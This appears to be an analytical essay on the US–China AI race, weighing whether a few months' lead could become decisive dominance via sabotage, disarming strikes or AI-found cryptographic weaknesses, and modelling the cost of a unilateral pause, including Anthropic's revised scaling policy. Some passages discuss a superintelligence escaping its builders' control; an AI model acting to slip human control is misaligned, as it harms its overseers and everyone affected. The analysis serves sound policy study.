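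AI systems that do research also need chips to run. By November the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day. A developer with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between running AI researchers, running their experiments and serving customers. A large stock of chips therefore becomes more valuable as research becomes more automated, which favours the American companies over their Chinese followers even if their models are equally good.

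### Have leads been widening?

If faster research were widening the leaders' advantage, the best followers should have fallen further behind since late 2025. Epoch's scores for Moonshot's main models are one way to check this.

| Moonshot model | Released | Behind the leaders, in months | Below the best model on sale, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
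| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

The lag in months fell steadily, while the gap in points rose and fell with no clear trend. If the leaders had improved twice as fast as before from November 2025 while Moonshot kept its own pace, the gap would have grown by almost 10 points by July, but it grew by one. Each score has an error of about two points, so these figures rule out an advantage that large for the leaders, but not a small one.

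Moonshot may have kept up by speeding up its own research with AI, learning from the leaders' models, or both. The leading American companies have not pulled away from one another either. In October, Google was closer to the front than at any time since February.

On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind in early December, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 is 8 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. The comparison is rough because it mixes two indexes and Fable 5.2 was an unusually large step. But it fits what the arithmetic predicts when everyone speeds up, since a three-month lag in December was worth about as many points as a five-month lag in April.

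A lead could be widening inside the companies without showing up in public scores. If a leader withholds each model for four months and works at twice its old speed, its unreleased progress equals eight months of work at the old pace, and no follower can copy or use it. A leader that expected its AI to transform research would have good reason to withhold its models for longer.

When a developer holds back, what it chooses to stop matters more than it used to. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast, a developer that kept training models but stopped using AI to do the research would take a year to make the progress an otherwise equal rival makes in about seven months. It would fall about five months further behind each year, and more if the rival's AI kept getting better at research.

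## Could a larger lead be turned into lasting dominance?

A lead of three or seven months would be decisive only if AI research had sped up many times over and the leader could then disarm its rivals, or shut down their AI programmes, before they reacted. A two-year lead would give the leader more room for error, but the leader would still need a way to counter its rivals' nuclear weapons. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, but it did not come to dominate the Soviet Union.

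### What domination takes

Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority in technology and other areas great enough for "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* uses the same definition and notes that if the winner lacked such an advantage, other countries could together resist it and might eventually catch up. A state that fell behind would then suffer ordinary economic and military losses, which it could recover from.

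To get such an advantage, a leader needs a large gap in capability, a way to turn the gap into power, enough time to do so before rivals respond, and the will to go through with it. The chance of all four is

P(gap) × P(route, given the gap) × P(time, given both) × P(will, given all three).

If each of the four steps had an even chance once the earlier ones were in place, the leader would end up dominant one time in 16. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone can find every step plausible and still think lasting dominance unlikely. A one-in-16 chance of permanent subjection would still frighten any government.

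Some models of the race leave out these steps. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first country to control an AGI will dominate the others absolutely in every field. Roussel and colleagues instead use a variable "winner's advantage", which runs from 0, where winning brings no special benefit, to 1, where the winner takes all. It depends partly on how fast winning leads to military superiority. The smaller the advantage, the easier it is for both sides to keep to a mutual pause.

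A short lead could become a large gap if AI greatly speeds up AI research, which has not yet happened on the scale required. Even if it does, the leader would still have to turn better AI into power over other states.

### From better AI to power

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, for example with next-generation drones or a cyberattack that suddenly destroyed their critical infrastructure, but the rivals would keep their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly", the only level that fits Bostrom's definition, could neutralise those weapons too. AI might reveal where submarines and mobile missile launchers are, or help build a missile defence that stopped whatever survived a first strike.

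Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Cortés was also helped by tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic.

A country might also dominate by outgrowing everyone else. AI agents turn capital into labour, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend increasingly on how many AI chips it has. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. To reach 90%, its economy would have to grow 27-fold relative to the rest of the world's. That would take about 22 years if the US economy grew 20% a year and everyone else's grew 3%, or five years if it doubled every year.

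But rivals with their own AI would not keep growing at 3%. If a follower's economy also began doubling every year, seven months after the leader's did, the leader would pull ahead by a factor of 1.5 and then no further. To outgrow a close follower, a leader must either stop it from following or keep raising its own growth rate. If the leader did outgrow the follower, nuclear weapons would be little help to the follower, because no government could credibly threaten war over another country's growth rate.

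Stopping a rival's AI programme is the most plausible use of a short lead, since it requires much less than conquest. A leader with better hacking tools could corrupt a follower's training runs or disable its data centres, and each month of delay would lengthen the lead. In the nearest precedent, Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them within months. A leader would have to repeat such attacks many times against a rival that was watching for them.

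### Nuclear weapons as an obstacle

A country facing conquest can threaten nuclear retaliation. *Strategic Preemption* offers a formula for when a disarming strike is worth trying anyway. If π is the probability that the strike destroys all the victim's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attack itself, then the attacker gains on average only if victory is worth more than

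V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

I is small by comparison and can be left out. With a 50% chance of success, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of victory to the attacker is at least as great as the harm from retaliation. At 90%, it has to be only a ninth as great, and at 99% about a hundredth. So AI could weaken deterrence well before it made a first strike safe.

A 90% chance of sinking every US missile submarine at sea would be very hard to achieve. There are usually eight to ten of them. If an attacker had a 90% chance of finding and sinking each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would sink all ten only about 35% of the time. To have a 90% chance of sinking them all, it would need about a 99% chance against each. A single surviving submarine could destroy dozens of cities. However, assuming independence favors the defender. A breakthrough in sensing might expose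 every submarine at once, and the chance of sinking the whole fleet would then be the same as the chance of sinking one submarine.

The political scientist James Fearon argues, in a 2025 RAND collection cited by Rendall and colleagues, that such methods could fail against countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues also report the opposite view, that people speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That comparison is a good reason not to be certain, but it gives no reason to think that any particular breakthrough is possible.

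States would also adapt. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes how a government that fears losing its command system in a first strike can automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union did with its Dead Hand system. This restores deterrence but raises the risk of accidental war. Other ways of restoring deterrence are slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI greatly sped up science, an adversary might find new weaknesses in a state's forces faster than the state could rebuild those forces.

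### Do slow factories protect the follower?

Sceptics often reply that a leader would need years to build whatever its AI invented, and that rivals would have caught up by then. This is only half right, because the follower has to build its defences too. Once the leader's weapon is in service,

months of advantage = lead + months the rival needs to field an answer − months the leader needs to field the weapon.

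A leader with a seven-month lead might start building a weapon that takes 24 months to produce. If the rival's defense also takes 24 months, the leader still gets a seven-month advantage, but it starts two years later. If the defense takes only 12 months, the rival is safe five months before the weapon is ready. If it takes 36, the advantage lasts 19 months. Slow production therefore helps the rival only if the defense takes no longer to build than the weapon.

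Even so, a long wait gives rivals time to steal the design, form alliances, or start on defences as soon as they suspect what is coming. The formula assumes that they do nothing until they have equally good AI.

### Leaks and sabotage

A leader that could keep nothing secret would have no advantage over its rivals. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied so much detail that the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of an American one. AI models are easier to copy than bombs. But if research were running ten times as fast as today, a thief who took a month to get a stolen model working would by then be behind by ten months of progress at today's pace. Leaks would therefore do less to erode a lead if progress were fast, and the case for a decisive lead depends on fast progress.

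Rivals might also act before the advantage matured. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would sabotage another's bid for dominance, for example by degrading its training runs or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. They argue that this threat would deter any state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend clear warnings about which acts would bring which response, openness about data centres, and building them far from cities.

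Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would go so far. They note that cyberattacks might not work, and that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late. Citing a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on preventive attack, they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that an obvious intelligence explosion might push a government to take that risk again.

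Another difficulty is that sabotage can also help the leader. If AI projects are as easy to disrupt as Hendrycks and colleagues think, the country with the best AI is probably also the best at disrupting them. The threat of sabotage should work well against a slow, visible bid for dominance by a country whose data centres rivals can find, but much less well against a few months of hidden software progress.

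### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Few actors can have had this ability, which an intelligence agency would badly want. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding how they found the weaknesses and exactly when. They say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, and pose no immediate threat to the public.

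Government accounts vary in tone. In a notice on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, pose "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information (Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). On the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said jointly that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, saying it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

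These statements would all be true of an attack that is too difficult for criminals but within reach of a well-funded state. The NSA also suggested 3,072-bit RSA, a common encryption method with a longer key, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet switch, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought RSA was completely broken. But officials had a motive to reassure people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency prices had plunged that week and that the companies and the administration coordinated their statements to calm fears.

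Even if the weaknesses are serious, exploiting them would fall well short of a decisive advantage. At least two companies found them, so no developer had a monopoly. A state could use them to read secrets and perhaps forge digital signatures. That would be very valuable, but the Allies read much of Germany's coded radio traffic in the Second World War and still had to fight for years.

The time available to an attacker is more worrying. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. But American agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to move the rest. Messages an adversary has already recorded will stay vulnerable permanently. Because defence takes far longer than attack here, an attacker could benefit for years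 from a lead of a few months.

The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, which then warned the whole world, including rivals. Washington chose to give up part of the advantage to protect its own systems. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows whether the agencies exploited the weaknesses before the warning, or whether they still do.

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Anthropic's pause began in October and has set it back nearly two months, according to one source, who added that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If that figure held for code-breaking, about a month of the lead would remain. The lead may be larger, since the best open-weight models,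 nearly all of them Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October.

The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Every foreign laboratory also knows from the public warnings that there is something to find. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless thinks the government is right to decide how such work proceeds. The episode suggests that a company with a militarily decisive AI would not keep control of it for long, because its own government would intervene.

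### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Only the United States had the bomb for those four years, which makes this the best historical test of whether a lead turns into dominance.

The United States gained surprisingly little from its monopoly on atomic weapons. The monopoly reassured western Europe and may have discouraged a Soviet attack there. But it did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia or the blockade of Berlin in 1948, or persuade Stalin to accept the American plan for international control of atomic energy.

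Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But for most of that period the United States could not have won such a war quickly. It had nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, with some 30 aircraft able to carry them, and it did not know where the main Soviet nuclear sites were. In 1949 an American military study, the Harmon report, examined a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It found that the attack might kill 2.7 million people but would not by itself force a Soviet surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe.

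The United States failed to turn its early nuclear lead into lasting dominance partly because of practical limits, but also because a state can lack the will to use an advantage even when it has the means. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the United States stayed ahead in both the number and the quality of its nuclear weapons through the 1950s. By 1955 it had more than 2,000 warheads and the Soviet Union had about 200. Yet NSC-68, a 1950 review of American strategy, had rejected preventive war, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. In the early 1960s, when China did not yet have a bomb, the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme but again did not act.

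An AI lead would be easier to turn into lasting dominance than the American nuclear monopoly was in some ways, and harder in others. Atomic bombs were slow to make and couldn't help find Soviet laboratories, whereas a developer can copy an AI model onto thousands of chips within hours and use it to search for targets. Sabotage by computer might also kill nobody, so a government could order it with far fewer qualms than a nuclear attack. But in 1948 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, while China now has more than 600. The American nuclear lead was also seven times as long as the lead the United States has held over China in AI.

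### Three, seven and twenty-four months

If a leading state pauses, its rival can gain a decisive lead only by closing the existing gap and then opening a new one. The last column below assumes that a rival now seven months behind keeps its current pace throughout the pause and that the paused state learns nothing from the rival.

| Lead | How much longer the leader's tasks are, at the current doubling time | Progress the lead would represent if research ran ten times as fast | Pause that would give the lead to a rival now seven months behind |
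|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 2.5 years | 10 months |
| 7 months | 3.8 times | almost 6 years | 14 months |
| 24 months | about 100 times | 20 years | 31 months |

A company level with its competitors would give them a lead of three, seven or 24 months by pausing for that long. In either case, only the increase in the risk of a rival's dominance counts as a loss from holding back. A leader that pauses also gives up some of its own chance of dominance, if it wanted that.

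A three-month lead could be decisive only if nearly everything happened in software and research ran at least ten times as fast as now, and probably much faster. The leader would need an attack that used existing computers and weapons and worked the first time, either disabling every part of a rival's nuclear forces or damaging its AI programme so badly that the rival could not rebuild it. The leader's government would have to recognise the opportunity, trust a largely untested system and give the order within weeks, without the rival noticing. Each of these conditions is conceivable, but it is very unlikely that all of them would be met.

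A seven-month lead would give the leader time to test an attack and repeat it. Such a lead would most plausibly become decisive if the leader kept sabotaging the follower's AI programme until the lead had grown to several years. That would require the follower to tolerate the sabotage or never find out who was behind it. A follower with nuclear weapons and an AI programme it thought vital to its survival might find out who was responsible and refuse to tolerate it.

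If research sped up tenfold, a 24-month lead would put the leader 20 years ahead at today's pace of progress. The leader could build new hardware as well as software, and it would need less luck. But its rivals would also have two years to steal its work, harden their forces or threaten its data centres, so it would still need either a way to counter submarines or rivals that failed to act. Without a speed-up, a two-year lead would be an enormous commercial and military advantage but probably not a decisive one, given how little the United States gained from its four-year nuclear monopoly. No country is close to a two-year lead in AI, and the United States would have to stop for more than two and a half years before China had one.

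## Does the danger of racing shrink the loss or enlarge it?

The losses described so far depend on the winner of the race being able to control what it has built. But a race could also end in a war or in an AI that nobody controls, leaving no winner. This danger usually makes the loss from restraining alone smaller, because winning is worth less if the winner may not survive to benefit. How much smaller depends on how the danger changes when one side stops. Critics of racing argue that competition makes developers careless, so less competition should reduce the danger. Anthropic fears that the careful developers would be the ones to stop, leaving the careless ones in front.

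### One race with different dangers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an actor values winning at 100, a rival's win at 40 and a catastrophe at 0. Against a racing rival, it wins half the time if it races and a tenth of the time if it restrains. Without any danger of catastrophe, racing would be worth 70 and restraining alone 46, so the loss would be 24. If a is the chance of catastrophe when both race, and b the chance when the rival races alone, then

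P = 70(1 − a) and S = 46(1 − b).

| Catastrophe if both race (a) | Catastrophe if the rival races alone (b) | P | S | Loss (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 70 | 46 | 24 |
| 30% | 30% | 49 | 32.2 | 16.8 |
| 30% | 20% | 49 | 36.8 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 20% | 35 | 36.8 | −1.8 |
| 30% | 40% | 49 | 27.6 | 21.4 |

If the danger is 30% whether or not the actor holds back, the loss falls from 24, its value with no danger, to 16.8. If holding back lowers the danger to 20%, the loss falls further, to 12.2. If the danger is 50% when both sides race and 20% when only one does, the actor does slightly better by holding back alone. In the last row, the actor is the more careful side, and the danger rises to 40% when it drops out. The loss is then 21.4, which is well above 16.8 but still below 24. If the danger is 30% when the actor races (a), the danger when it holds back (b) would have to exceed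 46% for the loss to be larger than 24.

Restraint also can't always remove the loss. If a is 30%, an actor whose restraint made the rival's race completely safe would still lose 3.

The result depends heavily on how bad the actor thinks a rival's victory would be. With dangers of 30% and 20%, the loss is 27 if the actor considers a rival's win as bad as a catastrophe, but if it values a rival's win at 80, it gains 2.6 by holding back alone. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. By contrast, when the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, he thought it better to be enslaved by the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

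There is some evidence about the size of the danger, but very little about how a lone pause would change it. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner has raced. They base this on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Those answers are about AI in general, but to compare P with S, an actor needs to know how much the chance of catastrophe would change if it stopped and its rival did not.

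### If nobody can control the winner's AI

In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and mainly want to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that, if both hold, racing is extremely dangerous.

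An AI able to defeat any foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that country's survival. AI can give one side a decisive advantage only if it improves extremely fast, because otherwise rivals could keep up, or see the danger coming and intervene. Such fast progress would also leave developers less time to work out how to control the AI, so the more decisive the advantage, the more likely the winner is to lose control of the AI and the less likely it is to benefit from winning.

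If catastrophe is certain no matter who builds the AI, P and S are both zero and an actor loses nothing by stopping. If it is less than certain, the loss shrinks in proportion to the danger, as in the second row of the table.

Katzke and Futerman add two dangers. The first is that a rival that sees the project as a threat to its survival may attack the data centres. Secrecy doesn't solve this problem, because rivals that can't keep pace by stealing the research have more reason to attack. The second danger is to the winner's own political system. The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. In the example with dangers of 30% and 20%, if this lowered the value of winning from 100 to 70, the loss from holding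 back would fall from 12.2 to 4.1.

These are good reasons to think that P is low, but S may be low too. Katzke and Futerman say that each state would still race if it expected the other to. In their illustration, the payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. (Their table fits this description only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) The loss from restraining alone is then 1 and the gain from matching restraint is 8, so a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The threshold is low mostly because the gain is large, and the numbers only illustrate the structure of the game.

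They also describe a case in which racing is the better choice. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad whether China keeps control or not. A government concerned only with survival would go ahead, and would hold back only if it put its own chance of losing control above 20%.

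*The Manhattan Trap* is therefore a strong reply to anyone who thinks the winner takes everything and that winning is fairly safe. It is less persuasive to someone who expects the winner to gain only a temporary lead. That person has less reason to fear a race, though they also have much less reason to take part.

### If the careful developer drops out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, contains the opposite argument. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

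A simple calculation shows when this would be true. Suppose a careful developer's AI would cause a catastrophe 20% of the time if it won, and a careless one's 40% of the time. With even odds of winning, the overall danger is 30%. If the careful developer holds back and its chance of winning falls to 10%, the danger rises to 38%, because the careless one now wins 90% of the time. But if the careless developer takes more care once it has no close rival, and its figure also drops to 20%, the overall danger falls to 20%. Holding back lowers the overall danger only if the careless developer's figure falls below about 31%, a cut of nearly a quarter.

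Rendall and colleagues argue that racing leaves less time for safety research, draws money and staff away from it, encourages secrecy and tempts programmers to loosen restraints. A winner under less pressure could do better on all of these. But a company usually has several competitors. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI would still have Google close behind and little reason to relax. If one of only two leading states stopped, the pressure on the other would fall much more. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for a company than for the United States or China.

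The argument also requires the developer that pauses to be more careful than its rivals, and every developer can believe that of itself. If they all do, none will pause. Rendall and colleagues point out that even developers trying to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. This supports Anthropic's fear, but Anthropic's competitors can use the same point as an excuse to continue.

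The claim about lost safety research applies mainly to a long stop. A developer that paused for three months would still have its best models and the staff who built them, and it could move more of them to safety research. After two years, its models might be too old for researchers to learn much from them about the problems of the newest ones.

Some people go further and treat the danger as a reason to race. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a lead so it could later "cash in" part of it by spending extra time on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes a great deal. China would have to refrain from attacking first, and the United States would then have to intimidate or disarm it at an acceptable cost. The US government would also have to want to spend its lead on safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

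### What Anthropic promised, and what it promises now

From 2023, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

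Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded because a footnote contained an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version let it lower its safeguards whenever a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

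Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to the lack of action elsewhere. It had hoped that governments would see the dangers by the time models reached the higher thresholds, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Its other reasons had less to do with rivals. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left the company with a weak public case for action. A single company also couldn't implement some of the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable states' top-priority hacking operations "currently not possible". A developer that promises to pause until it has such protection may therefore have to pause indefinitely.

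The version in force from July 2026 contains two commitments to delay, both in Appendix A. They apply to "highly capable" models. Under Anthropic's definition, a model is highly capable if it could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if it is part of a dramatic acceleration that AI has probably caused.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
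- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

These are the two cases in which a developer should lose least by delaying. In the first, a developer far ahead can stop for a while and probably still win, so S is close to P. In the second, competitors are already careful, and Anthropic is only matching them. The commitments don't cover a close race against a careless rival. A developer loses most by stopping in that situation, and the public may also most want it to stop then.

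Anthropic was also in roughly that position for much of 2026, when only weeks separated it from OpenAI, so the first commitment would probably have required no delay. The capability threshold may not be far off. The policy counts a doubling in the pace of progress as dramatic if AI plausibly caused much of it and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to that, at 1.9 times the earlier pace.

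Since April the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover. The current wording is that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, which leaves the decision to its executives. If they go ahead with a model partly because competitors would create similar risks anyway, they must compare Anthropic's precautions with its competitors' and explain the benefits of continuing. If this reasoning is a major factor, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the board, must approve the decision.

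Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since breaking a promise to pause would have brought heavy public criticism. They still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they had already doubted that it would ever pause. They also note that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would bring expensive duties.

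### Would anyone follow?

All these calculations of S assume that the rival carries on, but supporters of a lone pause hope that it will stop too. Because a developer gives up a lot by pausing, a pause would be a believable sign that it considers the danger serious. Williams and Freund suggest that a pause could have "galvanized action" on the collective problem that Anthropic describes. Governments might regulate, and competitors might struggle to explain to their staff and customers why they were continuing.

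Anthropic disagrees. In *When AI builds itself*, it accepts that a single company could pause immediately, but expects this to achieve much less than a joint pause, because "it would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, which is how a player in a stag hunt behaves when unsure of the others.

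The "Pacing the Frontier" petition similarly asks the US government to help make a joint slowdown possible, but doesn't ask any company to go first. It shows each developer that many people at the others, including some of their leaders, want joint restraint to be possible. This is a reason to raise p, the probability that a rival will hold back. But signers give up very little by signing, and the petition doesn't reduce the loss if the rival races after all.

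The events of 2026 give the sceptics some support, since neither Anthropic's withholding of Mythos Preview nor OpenAI's training pause led the other company to hold back. But both were partial measures, so they don't show how rivals would respond to a complete halt.

Forms of restraint that cost companies less money have spread more easily. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies broadly like Anthropic's within months of the first one, and Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with similar policies by March 2026. The policies also helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Competitors could copy a written policy without giving up any sales, so its spread is little evidence of whether they would copy a pause. Williams and Freund worry that companies will now copy the weaker version.

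*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some evidence about how people respond to a rival's caution. In the laboratory experiment, pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but increased their risk of losing their gains. When the players were level, an unsafe choice by one nearly doubled the odds that the other would choose unsafely in the next round. Players who were behind took more risks, and players who were ahead took fewer. If developers behaved this way, a leader's pause would make its rivals more cautious, both by setting an example and by letting them move ahead. The paused developer would then be under more pressure to take risks itself.

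This is weak evidence about companies and states. The researchers didn't confirm the hypotheses they had registered in advance, and they found these patterns by exploring the data afterwards.

The actor doesn't need to be confident that its rival will follow. Suppose the rival will race unless the actor pauses, and might pause if it does. A lone pause is then worth trying if

chance that the rival follows > (P − S) / (R − S).

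Suppose that if both sides hold back, each has an even chance of winning and the chance of catastrophe is only 5%, so R is 66.5. If the danger is 30% when both race and 20% when the actor stops alone, stopping is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 41% likely to follow. If the danger when the actor stops alone is 40% instead, the rival must be at least 55% likely to follow.

Those figures apply to an actor that keeps holding back even if nobody joins it. It could instead pause briefly and resume if the rival ignored it. If this lowered its chance of winning only from 50% to 45% and left the danger at 30%, it would lose 2.1 if the attempt failed. An 11% chance that the rival would follow, and that both would then go on restraining, would be enough to justify the attempt. A failed attempt might also make the next one less convincing, which the calculation leaves out. Even so, the case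 for a short pause with an open invitation to others is much better than the case for stopping alone indefinitely.

### What formal models find

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of such a race in 2016. Each player chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Roussel and colleagues, who build on the model, report that competition leads players to skimp on safety, and that knowing more about each other's progress makes this worse. Having more players also makes it worse. But the model treats a catastrophe as no worse than complete subordination to a rival.

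Roussel and colleagues remove that limit. In their model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing, and the first to build superintelligence ends the race. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. Racing gives a state an advantage over a rival that pauses, and the size of that advantage depends on σ (sigma), the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

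If one of two equal states pauses while the other races, with σ at 0.1, the pausing state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%. But the chance of catastrophe falls by less than a fifth, from 15% to 12.3%, because the other state usually wins.

Their equations simplify if k is the number of times worse a catastrophe is than a rival's safe win, with both measured down from the state's own safe win. If w is the state's chance of winning when both race, pausing against a racing rival is the better choice when

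k > (0.85 / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − w).

The table gives the values of k at which pausing becomes the better choice, with σ at 0.1.

| Chance of winning if both race | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7 | 17.8 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| 90% | always better to pause | 2.0 |

In the example at the start of this section, a catastrophe is a loss of 100 and a rival's win is a loss of 60, so k is only 1.7. A state with those values would race against a racing rival even if it had a 90% chance of winning. Someone who thinks human extinction is hundreds of times worse than defeat would pause in every row. The front-runner would pause at the lowest k, because it will probably win anyway. More uncertainty also favours pausing. When σ is 0.2, the k above which equal states would pause against a racing rival falls from 9.9 to 3.2.

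The model fixes the danger from a racing winner at 15%, whatever the other side does. It therefore leaves out the possibility that an unchallenged rival would take more care, or less. It also allows only one decision, so neither state can pause for a month and see what happens.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race of many rounds in a population of simulated players who tend to copy whoever does best. Unsafe players move faster by a factor v, but face a risk d of a disaster that wipes out their gains. Safe players move at normal speed and pay for their precautions. When the race is short and the final prize is far larger than anything earned along the way, everyone is better off if all play safe when

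d > 1 − 1/v.

Safety is risk dominant only when

d > 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe players are one and a half times as fast, the first threshold is 33% and the second is 78%. Between the two, all the players would do better by being safe, but they drift towards being unsafe.

The payoffs show why the second threshold is so high. Ignoring the small costs and earnings along the way, and measuring in shares of the final prize per round, the report's four payoffs are

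R = 1/2, S = 0, T = v(1 − d) and P = v(1 − d)/2.

The condition for risk dominance compares R + S with T + P. The loss from restraining alone, P − S, falls from 0.75 without danger to 0.3 when d is 60%, but disappears only when disaster is certain. The loss persists because a safe player who loses the race gets nothing, even if the winner then has a disaster. A careful developer that could take over after a rival's accident would lose less.

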